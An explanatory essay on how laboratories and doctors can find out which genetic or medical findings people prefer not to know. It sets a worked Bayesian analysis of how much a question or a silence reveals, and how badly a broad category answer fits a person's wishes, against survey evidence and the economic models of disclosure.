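# Finding out what people do not want to know: asking about broad categories or about specific facts

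## What it means to prefer not to know, and why asking is difficult

A laboratory has sequenced a woman's genome, all of her DNA, to look for the cause of her hearing loss. The same data could show a high inherited risk of breast cancer, which doctors can watch for and often prevent. They could also show that she will probably develop an untreatable dementia. She asked about neither, and the laboratory does not know which, if either, she would want to hear about.

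A preference not to know is a wish not to be told a certain fact, or any fact of a certain kind, about oneself. Whoever holds the facts has to find out whether a person has such a wish and what it covers, which is difficult because the question can give away part of what the person may not want to know. Most of the research concerns genetic testing, where a single test can reveal many facts that the patient never asked about. A relative who has spoken to the doctor first has the same problem, as does an adoption agency with a birth parent's medical file.

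A gene variant is a difference between people in the DNA of a gene. Most variants have no noticeable effect, but some raise the chance of a disease, as certain variants of the BRCA1 gene do for breast cancer. With a few, such as the mutation for Huntington's disease, a fatal hereditary brain disorder, nearly every carrier will develop the disease if they live long enough. A risk means that a person is more likely than others to fall ill, whereas a diagnosis means that the illness is already there. A healthy carrier of the Huntington's mutation therefore has a very high risk of the disease but no diagnosis yet.

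The woman's cancer result would be a secondary finding, a result that the laboratory deliberately looked for though it is unrelated to the reason for the test. Usage varies. Flatau, Reitt and colleagues (2018), in *Genomic information and a person's right not to know*, quote a US presidential commission's definition along these lines, alongside one from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics that calls much the same thing "incidental findings". A finding is actionable if doctors can do something medically useful about it, such as screening, prevention or treatment. The cancer risk is actionable and the dementia is not, though she might still use the news to decide when to retire or who should manage her money.

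### What the preference is about

James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, agreed to have his genome sequenced and published on the condition that nobody, himself included, be told his ApoE result, which bears on the risk of Alzheimer's disease (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, *Cassandra's Regret*, 2017). Watson refused a single fact, but someone else might refuse a whole class of facts, such as those about untreatable brain diseases. A third person might refuse everything except the answer to the question that brought them to the clinic.

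A person can consistently want different things at different ones of these levels. Watson could sincerely have said yes if someone had asked whether he wanted to know his genetic risks. Someone who says yes to a category may want to be told every fact in it, whatever it is. They may also mean that the category is worth having overall, because the useful facts outweigh the ones they would rather not know. The answer alone doesn't show which they mean, and only the first meaning permits the laboratory to report any particular fact in the category.

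A person may want to know one fact in a category but not another. *Would You Want to Know?* (2020), by the neuroscientist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, helps explain why. In their account, people weigh how the news would make them feel, whether they could act on it, and whether it would help them understand themselves and the world. A cancer risk and a coming dementia may be equally frightening but differ greatly in what the person could do about them. The category "serious health risks" groups them together because it is based on how bad the news is.

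Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero also count ignorance as deliberate only if the person is aware of the question, has a personal interest in the answer, and would decline it even for free. This excludes people who do not care about the answer. It also means that a woman who has never heard of a particular inherited dementia cannot have a preference about that disease specifically. At most, she has a preference about a broader class that includes it. Asking her about the disease by name makes her aware of it, so the question can create a preference as well as record one.

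### The right not to know

The Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention, protects the wish not to know in general terms. Everyone is entitled to know the information collected about their health, but "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". According to the treaty's *Explanatory Report*, this right extends to "this or that fact", and a patient can validly consent to the removal of a cyst while not wishing to know what it is.

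Germany's *Human Genetic Examination Act* (2009) is more detailed. It requires doctors to explain, before a genetic test, that the person may decline to learn all or part of the result and have it destroyed instead. The person's written consent then determines how much the doctor may disclose. If the person has chosen destruction, the doctor may not tell them the result. The act does not apply to research. It also does not list the "parts" of a result, so a doctor must work out how to divide up the possible findings from a whole genome.

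The philosopher Ben Davies (2020), in *The right not to know and the obligation to know*, describes the right as a claim not to be told, held against medical professionals in particular, so it is narrower than its name suggests. A father who reveals something about his son's risk by talking about his own genetic disease does not violate it. Defenders of the right argue that some news does real harm, especially where there is no cure, and that people should direct their own lives, including what they learn. Critics reply that the distress is often mild and passes, and that nobody can direct a life without the relevant facts. Davies considers the right weighty but not absolute, and the Oviedo Convention also allows exceptions. A 1997 UNESCO declaration on the human genome recognises the right too, but the lawyers Mirshekari and Zargari (2025), in *Critically Rethinking the Right Not to Know*,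 find that it is enforced inconsistently.

A doctor can observe a wish only after learning what it is, and the treaty offers no method for that.

### Two ways to go wrong

Someone who has information about a person can err by telling them something they did not want to know or by withholding something they did. A fixed policy prevents only one of these errors. A laboratory wrongs everyone who would have refused their results if it always discloses them, and everyone who would have said yes if it never does.

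Nobody can take back unwanted news, whereas withheld news can still be given later. In the case of the dementia, the woman may lose little by the delay, but with the cancer risk, the delay may use up the years in which prevention would have worked. Withholding is also harder to detect, because people who were not told may never find out. People who hear unwanted news can complain, so a hospital that judged its policy by complaints would underestimate the harm of withholding.

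In 1976, as Sunstein relates in his piece with Sharot, doctors told his mother that her husband had a fatal brain tumour and perhaps eighteen months to live. She went back into the hospital room smiling and told him it was only headaches. As Sharot and Sunstein reconstruct her reasoning, the news would hurt him, he could do nothing with it, and it would not much improve his understanding of his life. She may have been right, but he may also have wanted to use those eighteen months to say certain things to certain people. Spouses can reasonably ask each other on an ordinary evening whether they would want to know about a fatal tumour. She could hardly have asked him just after speaking to the doctors, because the question would have suggested that he had one.

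Her difficulty was one of timing. In advance asking, the holder asks everyone before anyone has found anything, so people can't infer a result from being asked. For the woman with hearing loss, this would mean asking before the laboratory searches her data for anything else. If the holder asks after a finding, it approaches only those about whom there is something to tell, so they can infer from being asked that something was found. People can also learn of a finding without being asked anything. Davies points out that some medical advice makes sense only for a patient with a particular condition, so a doctor who gives the advice reveals the condition.

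The asker must also choose how broad to make the question. A specific question asks whether someone wants to know one named fact, such as whether they carry the Huntington's mutation. A category question asks whether they want to know anything in a broad class, such as "serious health risks". Asking the specific question after a finding comes close to telling the person the result. The category question reveals less, but its answer covers facts the person might have wanted to treat differently.

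I call these two problems leakage and misfit. Leakage is how much being asked a question, or the way it is worded, changes what the person has reason to believe about the answer. It can be calculated. Misfit is the harm done when the holder applies a person's answer about a category to a specific fact within it, and the person would have answered differently about that fact. Asking everyone a long list of specific questions in advance would in principle keep both low, but people would have to decide whether they want to know about dozens of diseases, most of which they will never have.

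### How far refusal varies from one fact to another

None of this would matter much if everyone wanted to know either everything or nothing, because one question would show which. Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero have the best evidence on whether people divide this way. For their study, a survey company interviewed 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain face to face in their homes, using quotas to make each sample resemble the country's population. The interviewers asked about ten facts, five about death and divorce and five about more pleasant or neutral matters. The table gives the share who said they would not want to know each fact.

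| Fact | Germany | Spain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause of partner's death | 90.4% | 88.9% |
| Time of partner's death | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Time of own death | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| Cause of own death | 87.3% | 84.0% |
| Whether a new marriage will end in divorce | 86.5% | 85.8% |
| Result of a football match recorded to watch later | 76.9% | 70.4% |
| Christmas presents | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether there is life after death | 56.9% | 44.6% |
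| Whether an expensive sapphire is genuine | 48.6% | 54.3% |
| Sex of an unborn child | 40.3% | 34.7% |

Only 1.1% of the Germans and 0.6% of the Spaniards wanted to know everything. The share of Germans who did not want to know ranged from two in five to nine in ten, depending on the fact. There is reason for some caution about the exact figures, because some questions allowed "uncertain" as an answer (a third of Germans chose it for Christmas presents) and others forced a yes or no. The sapphire test would also have cost 50 euros, with no chance of returning the stone, so some people may have declined it to save money, which is not deliberate ignorance under the study's definition.

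For anyone thinking of asking about categories, the correlations matter more than the percentages because they show whether a person who prefers not to know one fact also prefers not to know related ones. In Germany, the correlations among the four questions about death were high, between .61 and .83. Divorce is also bad news, but its correlations with the death questions were only .25 to .32. The average correlation among the five pleasant or neutral facts was very weak, at .14.

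A rough calculation from the published German figures, counting "uncertain" as willing to know, suggests that about 7% of people would answer differently about the time of their own death and the time of their partner's. If the two answers were unrelated, about 20% would. For the questions about the afterlife and the sapphire, about 46% would answer differently, compared with 50% if the answers were unrelated. So "facts about when people will die" works tolerably well as a category, but "pleasant or neutral facts" does not.

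Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero also argue that the five negative questions form a single scale, so that anyone willing to learn one fact should also be willing to learn every fact that fewer people refused. The answers fit such a scale with a score of .95, above the usual threshold of .9. This score is less impressive than it looks because about 88% of people refused each fact, so predicting that everyone would answer "no" to every question would already score about .88.

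Guessing from a person's background is a poor substitute for asking. Education made no difference after adjusting for other characteristics. Age did, but more for some questions than others. Across both countries, the share of people who did not want to know when their partner would die rose only from 87.3% among those aged 18 to 35 to 92.3% among those over 50. For the sex of an unborn child, the share rose from 28.0% to 48.8%, so a guess about someone over 50 would still be right only about half the time.

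It is less clear how much of this applies to medicine. The study deliberately excluded tests such as those for Huntington's disease and HIV, and most of the answers were about hypothetical offers, since nobody can tell people the date of their death. The exception is the sex of a child, where people's answers seem to match what they do. In a Boston study that Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero cite, 42% of 1,340 women and partners declined to learn the sex when asked just before the ultrasound examination.

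People seem to refuse medical facts much less often than death dates. In the earlier studies of testing for diseases and infections that the two psychologists reviewed, typically 10% to 30% of people refused. *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025) pooled 92 studies with 564,497 participants from 25 countries and found that one in three people avoided medical information (Max Planck Society, *One in three people avoid information about their own health*). The paper's definition of avoidance includes delay, so some of that third may only have been putting off a test, and the share who would refuse the result outright is probably smaller.

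## How much a question gives away and how badly a broad answer fits

Suppose the genome of the woman with hearing loss could show any of four things besides the cause of her deafness. The numbers in the table have no clinical basis and were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Finding | Chance that she has it | People per 10,000 | Value to her of hearing it | Chance × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
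| Cancer risk, treatable | 1.0% | 100 | +10 | +0.100 |
| Heart risk, treatable | 0.5% | 50 | +8 | +0.040 |
| Muscle disease, untreatable | 0.4% | 40 | −6 | −0.024 |
| Early dementia, untreatable | 0.1% | 10 | −10 | −0.010 |

Nobody has more than one of the four findings, so 2% of people like her have a finding and 98% have none. The term "carriers" covers all of the 2%, whichever finding they have. Each value measures, on her own scale, how much better or worse it would be for her to hear the news than not to hear it, if it were true. Only the relative sizes of the values matter.

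### What she can infer from a question

Bayes' rule gives the belief she should hold after getting a question from the laboratory:

P(carrier | question) = P(question | carrier) × P(carrier) / P(question)

Suppose the laboratory asks a category question ("Would you want to hear about serious health risks?") only after a finding, so that every carrier is asked and nobody else is. The top of the fraction is then 1 × 0.02 and the bottom is 0.02, so her belief that she has something rises from 2% to 100%. The question doesn't help her tell the four findings apart, because each becomes fifty times as likely as before. The cancer risk is now at 50%, the heart risk at 25%, the muscle disease at 20% and the dementia at 5%.

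A specific question about the dementia, put only to people who have it, takes that one belief from 0.1% to 100%.

Leakage can be measured in bits, where one bit is one doubling of a probability. Going from 2% to 100% takes about 5.6 doublings, and going from 0.1% to 100% takes about 10.0. If a question goes to everyone with a finding in some class, and to nobody else, it leaks log₂(1/P) bits, where P is the share of people who have such a finding. The leak therefore depends on how common such findings are, and a vague label doesn't protect people if few of them have anything in the class. If half of all people had a finding in the class, the question would leak only one bit.

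Bits measure how much she learns but not how much it upsets her. The category question raises her estimate of her chance of dementia to 5%. That is still low, but it is fifty times her earlier estimate, and dementia may be the possibility that worries her most.

When the question is asked in advance, carriers and non-carriers are equally likely to get it, so the fraction reduces to the belief she started with. This holds for both the specific question about dementia and the category question.

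As a middle course, a laboratory that has already found something can send the same question to some people about whom it found nothing. These extra letters are called decoy invitations. If the laboratory asks k non-carriers for every carrier, a person who gets the question should put their chance of being a carrier at 1/(1+k).

| Non-carriers asked per carrier (k) | People asked per 10,000 | Belief after the category question | Compared with 2% |
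| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 100% | 50 times |
| 1 | 400 | 50% | 25 times |
| 4 | 1,000 | 20% | 10 times |
| 9 | 2,000 | 10% | 5 times |
| 49 | 10,000 | 2% | no change |

The first few decoys lower the belief the most, though they help less when the finding is rare. Nine decoys per carrier would also bring the belief after the dementia question down to 10%, but that is a hundred times the starting figure of 0.1%. Getting back to 0.1% takes 999 decoys per carrier, which means asking everyone.

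Governments have used the same method with warnings. In *Emotional Agency*, the economist Botond Kőszegi discusses the colour-coded terrorism alerts that the US Department of Homeland Security ran after 2001. If officials had issued alerts only for real threats, each alert would have caused so much fear that they would have issued them far too rarely. Kőszegi argues that this is partly why the department openly kept the alert level high even when it had little sign of danger. People are less frightened by a warning that is nearly always on, but they also learn less from it about when to worry.

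### What she can infer from silence

People who are never asked a question learn something too. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* states that the average of the beliefs a person might hold after seeing new evidence, weighted by how likely each is, equals their current belief. So if being asked a question can raise someone's belief, not being asked must lower it. When the laboratory asks only carriers, the 2% who are asked become certain that they are carriers, the other 98% become certain that they are not, and the average belief is still 2%.

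This silence is good news for most people, though only slightly, since they were already 98% sure they had no finding. But if a hospital asks only after a finding, everyone who knows about the policy learns a result, even if they are never asked. A patient who has heard that the hospital writes within eight weeks will take the lack of a letter by week nine as an all-clear.

The laboratory could make silence less revealing by not asking some carriers. If it asked only half of them, a person who heard nothing would still have a 1.0% chance of carrying something. But the carriers it did ask could be as certain as before that they carry something, and the others would lose their chance to hear about a treatable cancer. Decoys are better because they make the question itself less revealing.

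### What a broad answer costs her

The drawback of a category question is that one answer has to cover every finding in the category. If she says yes to "serious health risks", the laboratory will tell her whatever it finds, and the last column of the table adds up to +0.106. If she says no, she hears nothing and the total is 0. If she could answer separately for each finding, she would accept the first two and refuse the others, for a total of +0.14.

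These averages look tiny because most of the people they cover have no finding at all. If 10,000 women with her values gave a broad yes, 50 would hear about a disease they would have refused to hear about, while a broad no would leave 150 without news they would have wanted. A sensible woman with these values says yes and accepts an expected loss of 0.034 compared with answering item by item.

The general formula is short. Let G be the sum of chance × value over the findings she would want to hear about, and let H be the same sum over those she would not, with the minus sign dropped. Answering item by item is worth G. A broad yes is worth G − H and a broad no is worth 0. She picks the better of the two, so her loss from having only one answer to give is

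loss = G − max(G − H, 0) = min(G, H)

A broad answer's misfit is the smaller of the summed gains and the summed harms. Here those sums are 0.14 and 0.034, so the misfit is 0.034. A category fits perfectly when one of the sums is zero, meaning that she would want to know everything in it or nothing in it. How much the diseases differ medically doesn't affect the fit.

If she had watched her mother die of the dementia, hearing that she will get it herself might be worth −200 to her instead of −10. H would then rise to 0.224, more than G, so she should answer no to the whole category. (The switch comes at −116.) The loss would be 0.14, all of it from the cancer and heart risks, which she would still want to hear about as much as before. Her feelings about one finding, which one woman in a thousand has, would decide her answer for the other three. Someone reading her "no" on a form could not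 tell that she wanted to hear about three quarters of what the laboratory was likely to find.

For a given amount at stake, the loss from a broad answer is greatest when gains and harms are equal, which is also when she can't decide what to say. Some people hesitate over a broad question because they don't much care, but it serves people about as badly as it could when they hesitate because they strongly want to know some of what it covers and strongly want not to know other parts.

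The loss formula also assumes that she picks the better answer. The bioethicist Benjamin Berkman, in *Is There a Right Not to Know Genetic Information about Oneself?*, doubts that people reliably do. Patients often sign consent forms they haven't read closely, and terms such as "actionable" have no settled meaning. In his view, few people want to stay ignorant of a serious but treatable risk, and most of those who do would suffer only mildly from hearing about it, so the bigger danger is that people refuse by mistake. The original numbers give him some support, since this woman would lose 0.14 from a mistaken no, four times her loss from the correct yes. But his argument covers only treatable conditions and explicitly leaves out diseases like Huntington's, so it doesn't show what to do about a category that contains both.

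### Splitting the category

The obvious fix is to ask about treatable and untreatable conditions separately. She says yes to the first and no to the second, the total is 0.14, and there is no longer a loss.

If the laboratory asks after it has found something, however, the narrower label reveals more. If it asks about untreatable conditions only when a person has one, the question raises her probability of having one from 0.5% to 100%, or 7.6 bits, and leaves her with an 80% chance of the muscle disease and a 20% chance of the dementia. She would have refused to hear about either, and now she knows that she has one of them. The table compares the options, and its leakage column is an average over all carriers, each of whom gets only the question that matches their finding.

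| What the laboratory asks about | Her loss from misfit | Leakage after a finding | Leakage in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One category | 0.034 | 5.6 bits | none |
| Treatable and untreatable | 0 | 6.5 bits | none |
| Each of the four findings | 0 | 7.3 bits | none |

The laboratory could ask every carrier about both classes, or even about all four findings, whichever one they have, but this would only delay the leak. Being asked would then reveal just that the laboratory had found something, which is 5.6 bits, as before. But if a carrier says yes to treatable findings and no to untreatable ones, and then hears nothing, she can work out that hers is untreatable, because the laboratory would have told her about a treatable one. To prevent this, she would have to give the same answer to every question, which amounts to answering about a single category.

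None of this happens when the questions are asked in advance. If a woman gives the same two answers before anyone has looked, and then hears nothing, she is probably one of the 98% for whom there is nothing to report. Her chance of having an untreatable condition rises from 0.50% to 0.51%.

So leakage and misfit trade off only when she is asked after a finding. Every refinement that makes her answer fit better then also gives more away, through either the question or the silence after it. Asking for detail in advance leaks nothing, but it takes effort and foresight. Someone has to guess which distinctions matter to her, and treatability may be the wrong one. Suppose she would want to hear about the muscle disease, at +6, so that she could move to a house without stairs, but still not about the dementia. Then the untreatable class is mixed as well, and she loses 0.010 even with the split.

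### Why standard theory has no place for a minus sign

Under the usual theory of rational choice, free information can be useless but never harmful, so the values of −6 and −10 need some defence.

The cancer risk shows why. Suppose a preventive operation would leave a carrier better off by 10 and everyone else worse off by 1. If a woman has to decide without knowing whether she is a carrier, the operation is worth 0.01 × 10 − 0.99 × 1, or −0.89, so she should decline it and get 0. If she can hear the result first, she will have the operation only if she is a carrier, which is worth 0.01 × 10, or 0.1, the figure in the first row of the opening table.

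The statistician I. J. Good published the general proof in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds versions of the argument in a paper by Hosiasson from 1931 and in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Whichever act is best without the evidence is still available after every possible result, so she can always ignore what she hears and do what she would have done anyway. In symbols, with acts a, results e and utility u,

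max over a of Σ P(e) E[u(a) | e] ≤ Σ P(e) × (max over a of E[u(a) | e])

On the left she chooses one act for all results, and on the right she chooses the best act for each. The two sides are equal if no result would change her choice, and otherwise the right side is larger. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends this inequality to evidence that the person is not certain of, such as a half-heard remark.

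In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell proved a related theorem about choosing between two sources of information. If one source is a blurred version of the other, everyone who maximises expected utility does at least as well with the more precise one, whatever decision they face. "You have one of these four findings" is a blurred version of "you have the dementia". By this standard, nobody has a reason to prefer the vaguer message to the specific one, or to prefer silence to either.

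For the dementia, the theory allows a value of zero, since she could do nothing about it, but not −10. The proof assumes that she cares only about what happens to her, but someone who would spend fifteen healthy years dreading a disease also cares about what she believes in the meantime.

The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy dropped that assumption in 2001. In their theory of "psychological expected utility", people also get utility from anticipating the future, so hope and fear count as well as outcomes. *Information Greenhouse* (2024), a model of how doctors inform patients, still uses this account, in which people avoid information because they expect it to hurt.

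Fear alone isn't enough to produce a negative value, though. Suppose her dread of the dementia is proportional to its probability, from 0 at no risk to 10 at certainty. At a risk of 0.1%, her dread is 0.01. If the laboratory always tells people whether they have it, dread rises by 9.99 for one woman in a thousand and falls by 0.01 for each of the other 999. These changes cancel exactly, so before the test she should be indifferent. She has a reason to refuse only if a risk of one in a thousand bothers her much less than a thousandth as much as certainty would. Many people probably feel this way about rare diseases, because they never think about them. The opening table takes this to the extreme by counting no relief for people who turn out to be clear. For someone who already worries every day because the dementia runs in her family, the relief could be large, and the −10 would overstate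 her reasons for refusing.

### The kindly doctor who cannot keep quiet

A similar leakage occurs in an economic model in which saying nothing gives information away. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, ask how much an expert should pass on when beliefs themselves affect a person's well-being. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005), in *New Developments in Physician Agency*, set out the model in formulas. A patient is waiting for an operation that may be low-risk or high-risk, and only the doctor knows which. The doctor can prove whatever they choose to tell, and wants only what is best for the patient. The patient can say beforehand whether they prefer to know things early or late.

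Let p be the probability that the patient gives to the low-risk operation, starting at 1/2. For a patient who prefers to find out late, the feelings before the operation are worth

ap − b(p − 1/2)²

The first term is the pleasure of expecting a good outcome, and the second is a penalty for moving away from uncertainty in either direction. For patients who prefer to know early, the second term has a plus sign.

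For example, a patient who prefers to find out late might have a = 4 and b = 4. Not knowing is worth 2 to this patient, good news is worth 3 and bad news is worth −1. If the doctor always tells, the patient gets 1 on average, which is less than the 2 from not knowing. Both the doctor and the patient therefore know that the doctor should say nothing.

But suppose the doctor looks at the chart and the operation is low-risk. Telling the patient would now raise their well-being from 2 to 3, and a doctor who cares about the patient will do so. The patient can see this coming. If the doctor says nothing, the operation must be the dangerous kind, and the patient's well-being falls to −1 without anyone having said a word. Barigozzi and Levaggi call this the "no news is bad news" effect. Since silence no longer protects anyone, the doctor ends up telling every patient everything, including those who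 would have preferred not to know. (In these formulas the argument needs a to be more than half of b. Otherwise the patient dislikes certainty so much that even good news is unwelcome, and the doctor can keep quiet.)

A kind doctor can give away a result because kindness makes what the doctor says depend on what the doctor has seen. Results are revealed in the same way when the laboratory asks only carriers, and when the woman who refused one class of results then hears nothing. Caplin and Leahy, as quoted by Barigozzi and Levaggi, argue that information must be "kept out of the hands of empathic caregivers" and left to someone neutral who follows a fixed rule. Asking patients in advance comes close to this if the laboratory keeps to their recorded answers after it has seen the results. If it makes exceptions for good news, patients can again infer results from its silence.

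In Kőszegi's model, how much a doctor's silence gives away depends on whether the doctor is certain to have a result. If so, the patient learns everything. The doctor reveals the best news, so silence means something less than the best, so the doctor reveals the next best as well, and so on down to the worst. If the doctor might have no result, the doctor can withhold bad news, because the patient can't tell why the doctor is silent. If outcomes are spread evenly from worst to best, the model implies that a doctor who has a result nine times out of ten withholds roughly the worst 24% of results, and one who has a result half the time withholds the worst 41%. Barigozzi and Levaggi add that a second doctor reveals more bad news than the first, because two doctors with nothing to report look more suspicious than one.

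The pattern changes again in one version of Kőszegi's model, where the patient has to choose a treatment and might choose badly in ignorance. The doctor may then reveal good news and very bad news but withhold anything in between, because only the very bad news would make ignorance dangerous. For genetic findings, this suggests that patients can infer less from a laboratory's silence about the dementia if they know that many laboratories never look for it. If a laboratory has promised to look and to report anything treatable, patients can no longer attribute its silence to not having looked.

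Kőszegi also points out a weakness of fixed rules. It is often hard to describe in advance all the circumstances in which an expert should do one thing rather than another, and people consult experts partly because experts can judge such cases when they arise.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The calculations treat her values as known, but the laboratory is still trying to find them out, and she may not know them herself. Berkman cites psychological research showing that people overestimate how much and how long bad news will upset them, and notes that their wishes change when they marry or have children. If she would get used to the muscle disease within a year and be glad of the time to plan, her −6 is a mistaken forecast. She may also have no definite value to report, only a sense that the news would be somewhere between mildly useful and dreadful. *Can free evidence be bad?*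 shows that Good's theorem doesn't hold for people with such imprecise beliefs or desires, given plausible theories of how they should choose. So vagueness may be a reason to refuse free information even without fear.

Doctors can misjudge a patient's values too. Glycopantis and Stavropoulou (2011), in *The supply of information in an emotional setting*, model a doctor who can only guess whether a patient likes detail. A man with severe heart disease has a 40% chance of living two years and a 60% chance of living ten, if he follows the doctor's advice. The doctor can tell him that, or can give him only the average, 6.8 years. Some patients would prefer the average, and others would be angry to learn that the doctor had withheld the details. In the model, if the doctor misjudges what the patient prefers, the patient ignores the recommendation, so the mistake can leave the patient untreated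 as well as upset.

Asking after a finding may also change the values. A woman who says no in advance still believes she has a 2% chance of carrying something, while a woman who says no after a finding knows she carries something and has to live with a 50% chance that it is the cancer risk and a 5% chance that it is the dementia. If her values stayed the same, her answer would too, because every probability has risen fifty-fold and the balance between gains and harms has not changed. But "no" was given a value of zero on the assumption that it left her ignorance undisturbed, which is no longer possible. Some people will then say yes only because knowing is better than suspecting, and the laboratory can't tell them apart from people who wanted to know all along.

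The assumption that nobody has two findings makes little difference here. If the four were independent, 1.99% of people would have at least one, instead of 2%. The assumption fails for long lists. With a hundred independent findings at 1% each, 63% of people would have at least one, and asking a category question only of them would leak less than one bit. Also, unlike in the example, hearing about a real cancer risk doesn't rule out the dementia risk.

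Finally, she can infer things from a question only if she knows which people the laboratory asks. In one of Kőszegi's examples, a patient who has heard that specialists admit people to hospital only when the results are really bad takes admission as terrible news, while someone who has never heard this finds it merely inconvenient. Patients who take everything at face value are better off in his model, because a kind doctor can spare their feelings without arousing suspicion.

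Most people will be unsure whether the laboratory writes to everyone or only to carriers. Suppose she thinks the two equally likely before the letter arrives. Her belief that she has something should then rise only from 2% to 3.9%, because if the laboratory wrote only to carriers, she would probably not have got a letter. If she had been 90% sure that it writes only to carriers, her belief should rise to 17%, even if the laboratory has written to everyone and has not yet looked at a single genome. To get the benefit of advance asking, a laboratory therefore has to convince people that everyone gets the same letter.

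## Drawing the categories

A laboratory that wants to ask the woman with hearing loss in advance what she does not want to know still has to sort hundreds of possible conditions into a few categories. Each way of sorting them depends on a guess about why people want or refuse information about their health.

Many people want every result they are offered. Wynn, Martinez and colleagues (2016), in *Research Participants' Preferences for Hypothetical Secondary Results from Genomic Research*, asked 219 people in genetic studies at Columbia University about eleven kinds of result, and 73% wanted all of them. Jamal, Robinson and colleagues (2017), in *When bins blur*, surveyed 202 patients in a trial of whole-genome sequencing, and 61% wanted all their results. Any set of categories works for these people as long as they can choose every category. Where the lines between categories fall matters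 to everyone else, so an average over all patients is a poor test of whether the lines are in the right places.

### Medical usefulness

In 2011 Berg, Khoury and Evans proposed sorting the results of genome sequencing into a few "bins". Bunnik, Janssens and Schermer describe a version with five bins in *A tiered-layered-staged model for informed consent in personal genome testing* (2012). The first bin is for results that doctors can act on, and the second is for results that matter in planning a family. The third is for sensitive results that people may not want, such as ApoE, the result Watson refused. The fourth is for valid predictions of diseases that nobody can prevent or treat, and the fifth is for results with no clear medical meaning.

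The bins overlap because they sort results by several criteria at once. A BRCA1 variant is actionable, but a woman could also pass it on to her children, so it fits both of the first two bins. ApoE could go in the third bin because it upsets people or in the fourth because medicine has had little to offer. Someone who says yes to one bin and no to the other needs to know which one the laboratory will use. The third bin is also circular, because an expert has to decide beforehand which results people will find sensitive, and the laboratory was supposed to find that out by asking them.

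Many other schemes separate actionable results from the rest. This assumes that people want news because a doctor can act on it. Brothers, East and colleagues (2017), in *Eliciting Preferences on Secondary Findings*, note that some experts count only medical treatment as action, while others include buying insurance or changing one's habits. Under the broader definition, almost any disease is actionable for somebody.

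Cléophat, Dorval and colleagues (2021), in *Whether, when, how, and how much?*, heard people give reasons for wanting or declining a result that did not depend on whether the condition was treatable. They held eight focus groups in Montreal and Quebec City with 29 cancer patients and 32 members of the public, and asked everyone to imagine being a cancer patient whose genome analysis had also revealed a risk of another condition. Most people wanted to hear about a predisposition to high cholesterol, which doctors can treat, but some thought it too minor to worry about during cancer or wanted to wait until they had recovered. Most also wanted to hear about a predisposition to Alzheimer's disease. Their reasons included planning a career, warning relatives and leaving memories behind, none of which requires a treatment.

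The Columbia survey gives a rough idea of how often a line based on treatability fails. Wynn and colleagues describe 56 people who wanted some results but not others. Of these, 17 refused only Alzheimer's disease, Huntington's disease or both, and 4 refused those two along with pancreatic cancer and depression, for which the survey described treatment as poor or unreliable. The researchers found no pattern in the other 35. Treatability therefore fits the choices of at most 21 of the 56, and probably fewer, because anyone who refused only one of the two brain diseases still accepted a result about an untreatable condition. In the whole sample, 8% refused at least one condition with an effective treatment. However, these were answers to a questionnaire, and some of the scattered refusals may have been careless.

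Some refusals had little to do with the disease. People who felt a stronger need to keep genetic information from relatives, employers and their medical records had about half the odds of wanting everything. In the Canadian groups, some people hesitated over Wilson's disease, a treatable inherited disorder of copper metabolism, because they feared that the result would make it harder for their children to get insurance. Sorting diseases into categories will not capture an objection to who else might find out, so a form would have to ask about that separately, or the laboratory would have to offer better confidentiality.

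### Tiers, layers and stages

Bunnik and colleagues wrote about companies that sell genome tests online, often with no doctor involved. A customer may buy risk estimates for dozens of diseases at once. Explaining every disease would overwhelm the customer, but a general description of "genetic risks" would leave out what they need to know to refuse particular estimates. Bunnik and colleagues propose a solution with three parts.

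The tiers are classes of results that the customer can accept or decline. A company might base them on the disease (how severe it is, whether anything can be done, when it starts, whether it is psychiatric) or on the quality of the test. The layers determine how much the customer has to read. Everyone sees a short first layer with eight items, including the purpose of the test, its limitations, the risks, the available tiers and who can access the data. Customers who want details of each disease can find them in further layers. The customer consents in stages, once before buying, again for each tier before seeing the results, and again before each later update.

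Layered information doesn't help people who read only the first screen, and Bunnik and colleagues expect many customers to do that. A customer might then decline "psychiatric diseases" without seeing which conditions the company includes. A conversation can work better because the doctor can notice what the patient has not understood. According to *Informed consent practices for exome sequencing*, some Dutch clinical geneticists start the conversation with a short explanation and adapt the rest to the patient.

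The stages deal with changes in what a category contains, a problem that other schemes mostly ignore. If someone declines to learn about untreatable diseases and a treatment for one of them arrives five years later, the laboratory has to decide whether the old refusal still covers that disease. If it asks for consent again at each update, it doesn't have to guess.

Sorting by the quality of the test also deserves more attention than it gets. Suppose a test correctly flags 99% of the people who will develop a disease and wrongly flags 1% of those who won't. If one person in ten develops the disease, someone with a positive result has a 92% chance of getting it. If one person in a thousand does, the chance is only 9%. Most schemes would put both results in the same class if both diseases were severe and untreatable, but a person could easily want to hear one and not the other. Bunnik and colleagues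 suggest letting people combine conditions, for example by asking to hear about very severe diseases only if the test predicts them well. That would fit people's wishes better, but it is a lot to work out on a web page before buying a test, and they describe the contents of their model as preliminary.

### Severity

*What is a 'serious' genetic condition?* notes that the word "serious" has no clear legal or social definition, although screening programmes rely on it. A research team at the health care provider Kaiser Permanente Northwest found it hard to define when building categories for carrier screening before pregnancy. A carrier is a healthy person with a genetic variant that could make their child ill, usually only if the other parent also has a variant in the same gene.

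*Generating a Taxonomy for Genetic Conditions Relevant to Reproductive Planning* (Korngiebel, McMullen and colleagues, 2016) describes how the team revised its categories. The first version had four: conditions that kill in childhood, treatable conditions, conditions that start late or vary a lot, and conditions that affect quality of life. Later the team separated intellectual from physical impairments and added distinctions for variability, which brought the total to twelve. That was too many, and a lot of conditions fitted more than one category, so the team eventually settled on five: significantly shortened lifespan, serious, mild, unpredictable, and beginning in adulthood. Everyone would receive results about conditions that significantly shorten lifespan, and people could say yes or no to each of the other categories.

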